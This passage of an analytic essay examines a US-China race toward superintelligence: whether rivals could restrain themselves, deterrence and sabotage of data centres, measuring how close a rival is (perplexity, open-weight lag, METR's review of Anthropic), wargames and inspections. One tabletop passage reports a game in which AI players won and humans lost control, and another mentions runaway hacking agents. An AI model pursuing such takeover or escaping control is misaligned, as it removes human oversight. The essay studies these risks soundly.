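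| 70% of total | Low | Less than 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | More than 5.9 |

Restraint is therefore possible even if the winner takes everything, as long as both sides fear a catastrophe enough. It becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or when neither side is confident of winning. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon also found that cooperation can be stable, but only if the risk from unsafe AGI exceeds the benefit of being first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. If he is right, governments need to agree on restraint early.

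Unequal rivals are harder to restrain. Suppose one state would win an even race 80 per cent of the time, technological uncertainty is moderate and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. To keep pausing, the leader might then want to stop the weaker state by force. Roussel and colleagues do not model attacks, but this motive would be another reason to expect them from leaders as well as laggards.

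Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the international AI safety summits that began in 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern but much weaker evidence that governments would give up a lead. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has cited the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI.

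Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. States could try some of these measures without an agreement, such as hardening their data centres, but a pause would be much easier to sustain if each side could check what the other was doing.

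Checking a rival's progress can improve safety early in an AI race but reduce it near the end, according to Tan. A state that sees its rival is years from AGI has time to work on safety. If it learns that the rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system. The same news could prompt an attack, much as a report that a nuclear programme has passed its first hurdle does in Bas and Coe's model.

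### How racing could lead to war

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes war more likely even if nobody plans a preventive attack. Armies would hand more decisions to machines and leave people less time to think in a crisis. Each side would also find it hard to judge how much AI had strengthened the other, so both might expect to win a war. A secret cyberattack could make this worse if its victim entered a confrontation without knowing its systems were compromised.

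Taiwan is a particular danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. An AI race would make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable in a dispute that could already lead to war. Delaney points out that if fighting had started there, attacks on data centres in the United States would also look much less extreme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024. He wanted the United States to race ahead, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war to stop this. The large lead that might give American developers more time for safety research is also the shift in power most likely to alarm China.

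In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, which a race for military advantage would tend to discourage.

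Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are fully racing yet. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has also loosened some controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it thought its survival depended on staying ahead. But if American leaders keep describing AI development as a race, China may decide that it has to compete.

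### Rivals that already have nuclear weapons

China and the United States can already destroy each other's cities, whereas Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 could not do comparable damage to Israel. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, before China had a bomb, and even then the risk of retaliation helped to deter the attack. An open strike on American or Chinese data centres would be far more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless.

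They do not rule out an attack to stop a rival's lead, because the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Suppose a state considers nuclear war three times as bad as domination by its rival. If a strike would cut its chance of being dominated from 50 to 20 per cent, the state should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10 per cent. If a strike would cut that chance from 10 to 4 per cent, it should accept a risk of no more than 2 per cent. Leaders who were unsure about superintelligence would need to be very confident that they could control escalation.

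Covert sabotage is much easier to reconcile with nuclear deterrence. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation work poorly when a state cannot prove who attacked it. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, and because they can repeat them, they are under less pressure to act at once, as with air raids that are easy to repeat. The main risk is that a series of small attacks leads to a larger one that nobody intended.

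Nuclear weapons discourage a weaker state from attacking a rival that leads in AI, because the rival's weapons make an attack dangerous and the weaker state's own weapons make it safer to fall behind. If the weaker state came to believe that AI would soon make its weapons useless, it would have much less reason to hold off attacking while they still worked.

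## Advanced AI: can anyone measure how close a rival is?

A state that fears a rival's AI project needs to know how long it has to stop the project. AI has rough equivalents of the uranium stockpile and centrifuges used in breakout estimates, but no agreed equivalent of a weapon's worth of material.

### No 25 kg for AI

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to centrifuges. Large data centres are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. But Chinese developers have also rented chips elsewhere in Asia, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). A count of the chips inside China would therefore miss some of what they use.

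A chip count also gives a rival a poor idea of how fast a developer is improving its models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the American developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

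The IAEA can apply its 25 kg figure to every country because uranium-235 has the same properties everywhere. In AI, however, the same amount of computing power can produce very different models, and how dangerous a model is depends partly on what the other side can defend against.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gave probability *pᵢ* to each token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

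$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but points out that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln *pᵢ* is 260 for both. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 110, their perplexities are 7.4 and 10.6.

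Scoring by the letter instead of the token would fix that, but perplexity would still leave out everything a model learns after its initial training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they are nearly three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A rival relying on this measure would have thought OpenAI was making no progress.

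Developers also set their own thresholds, which can be hard to apply even with inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement with much less data.

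### How far behind are the public models?

Most published measurements compare developers with each other. A company can be three months behind the leader whether the leader is one year or twenty years from superintelligence, so these figures don't measure breakout time.

The usual comparison is between closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the gap between the two to estimate how far China is behind the United States.

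In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Amazon is American, so a lag in open-weight models is not the same as a lag between countries.

Other estimates are longer, depending on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for general ability and cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones.

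| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
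| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some developers tune their models to well-known tests. If so, public scores make the laggard look closer than it is. That could matter to a leading state deciding whether to attack, since Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

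A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that an earlier Kimi model was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index of AI capabilities, or 2 points a month. At half that pace, a six-month lag would have been a gap of only 6 points.

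Even a model well behind the leader can be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. A state worried about that ability should ask when a rival will have it, which it could not work out from the rival's place in the race.

### What stays inside the companies

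All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers also have stronger models that they have not released. Suppose China's best public model is three months behind America's. If the American developer's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones and the Chinese developer's are one month ahead, the real gap is six months. If those two internal leads are reversed, there is no gap.

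METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an observer can miss by looking only at public models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. When the newest internal models were included, the estimated pace of progress on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times the old one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

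METR estimated an overall speed-up of about 2 times, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had doubts because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may overstate real improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on whose models are included. With all developers' models, METR got only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

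Outsiders can check little of this. METR could share its main conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

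He has a point, but a government trying to judge its remaining time needs to know what is causing the progress as well as how fast it is, because a one-off improvement might soon run out, while a speed-up that feeds on itself could continue. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this. It also thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A suspicious rival could imagine that the redactions hid something much worse.

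Companies' public statements are not a safe substitute. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version described a speed-up of more than a factor of two as plausible. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

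Other figures instead overstate productivity gains. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

### How faster research shortens the warning

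Suppose a rival decides that it cannot tolerate an AI system able to do AI research without human help. It estimates that the leader, at its current pace, is nine months from building one. The rival would need six months to detect the final push, decide what to do and act, which leaves three months of slack. If the leader doubles its pace, the nine months become four and a half, and the rival is already six weeks too late.

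| Leader's pace compared with the old one | Time left | Slack after a six-month response |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1.3 times | 6.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | None |
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 1.5 months too late |
| 3 times | 3 months | 3 months too late |

The rival has no time left to wait at 1.5 times the old pace, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Even someone who fully accepted METR's conclusions therefore couldn't tell whether the rival had time to wait. A rival that took the twelvefold productivity figure at face value would think it had about three weeks.

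A change of pace partway through is worse for a rival that has planned to use all its slack. After three months at the old pace, the rival has six months left and needs all six. If the leader then doubles its speed, the rival has only three. A state could do the same with uranium by suddenly doubling its enrichment capacity, but it would have to install or improve many centrifuges, which inspectors might see.

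The example assumes that METR's measure applies to the final stage of the race. Designing a successor without human help may depend more on open-ended judgement than on the well-specified tasks METR measured, and AI could be slower to improve at such judgement. Progress could also be faster if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and he notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

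The rival would also have to choose what to attack. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. If the rival took six months to respond, several other models might have taken the lead in the meantime. Stopping one company would then achieve little, and the rival would need a much bigger attack to stop them all.

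### What wargames can add

RAND has tried to find out how officials might decide under this kind of pressure. In its Day After AGI exercises, participants face a crisis that is also a step towards much more powerful AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another scenario four times for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, asking a simulated committee of the National Security Council to recommend an American response.

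Exercises like these can reveal questions officials are unprepared for. They are much less useful for predicting an attack on an American AI project, because participants choose what the United States should do. Four runs would also be too few to estimate how often a real committee would choose force.

The AI Futures tabletop exercise has more sides, including AI companies, governments and a player who acts for the AI. In one game, an unusually worried and capable American government led an international pause, and humans kept control easily. In another, China was the worried and capable power and would accept neither a catastrophe nor American dominance. The AI systems won that game easily. China had less leverage than the United States, which may explain the difference, but so might the players or the goals the AI player drew.

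A more useful game for studying breakout would give a Chinese team conflicting estimates of American progress and vary how soon the project was due to finish. The designers could then see whether the team attacked because the project was nearly finished or because the team was unsure how soon it would finish.

### Inspectors, incident channels and talks

As with uranium, faster detection would give a rival more time. Suppose the rival's six-month response consists of four months to notice the final push and two to decide and act. If inspectors cut the four months to one, the response would take three months. At double the old pace, the rival would have six weeks to spare instead of being six weeks late, but at triple the old pace it would have no time to spare.

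METR's assessment shows that an outsider can learn a great deal when a developer cooperates, but the assessment took eleven weeks. Inspectors stationed permanently at a company could work faster, and Anthropic has agreed to have evaluators embedded there. However, METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, and Anthropic could redact METR's report. Beijing would have little reason to rely on such an arrangement for its security, and Washington would have as much reason to doubt a Chinese equivalent.

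Nuclear inspectors can report the weight of uranium without explaining how to build a better centrifuge. AI inspectors could report how fast a developer's models were improving without describing the methods used. But those methods are often the best evidence of the speed, so a rival would have to trust a figure it could not check. OpenAI's perplexity figures are a modest step towards a shared measure, and Pachocki admitted that publishing them showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

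Verification would matter most if developers agreed to slow down. Clark quotes a statement from leaders of several AI companies that society may need the option to "buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. This was consistent with his appeal, which was for a collective slowdown, but a rival could not infer from the appeal that anyone had slowed.

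In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. AI agents had already carried out several prominent hacks that year. If an agent accidentally broke into a foreign military network, the victim might mistake it for an attack, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

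An incident channel would not show either side how close the other was to superintelligence, though. Either side could also use it to lie, for example by blaming a runaway agent after sabotaging a data centre. The dialogue could do more if it led to shared definitions of what each side should report, such as a large training run or the first AI system to direct its own research. Without inspections, each side would still have to trust the other's reports.

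### Reassurance or a target list?

More visibility would help a rival most when the leader was moving more slowly than the rival feared. Suppose China thinks the leader is equally likely to be moving at the old pace or at double that pace. If China attacks at once to be safe, there is a 50% chance that it could have waited another three months. Accurate reports would let it wait in that case, much as better intelligence reduces mistaken wars in Bas and Coe's model.

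If the reports instead showed that the leader had doubled its pace, China would learn that it was already late by its own estimate. It might give up on stopping the project, or it might attack in haste, hoping that its estimate of the response time was too cautious. A report like METR's could therefore calm or alarm a rival, depending on what the rival already believed.

Visibility also helps an attacker choose targets. A list of data centres, power connections and backup sites would be as useful for planning bombing or sabotage as for checking a limit on computing power. Inspections of Iran's hidden uranium would have the same drawback.

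Governments could reduce this danger by sharing information on progress while keeping backup sites secret, so that a rival learned how much time it had without learning how to destroy everything. But they could never completely separate the two kinds of information, because an inspector checking that a developer was not running a second, faster project would need to know about all its large computers, including the ones the developer most wanted to protect.
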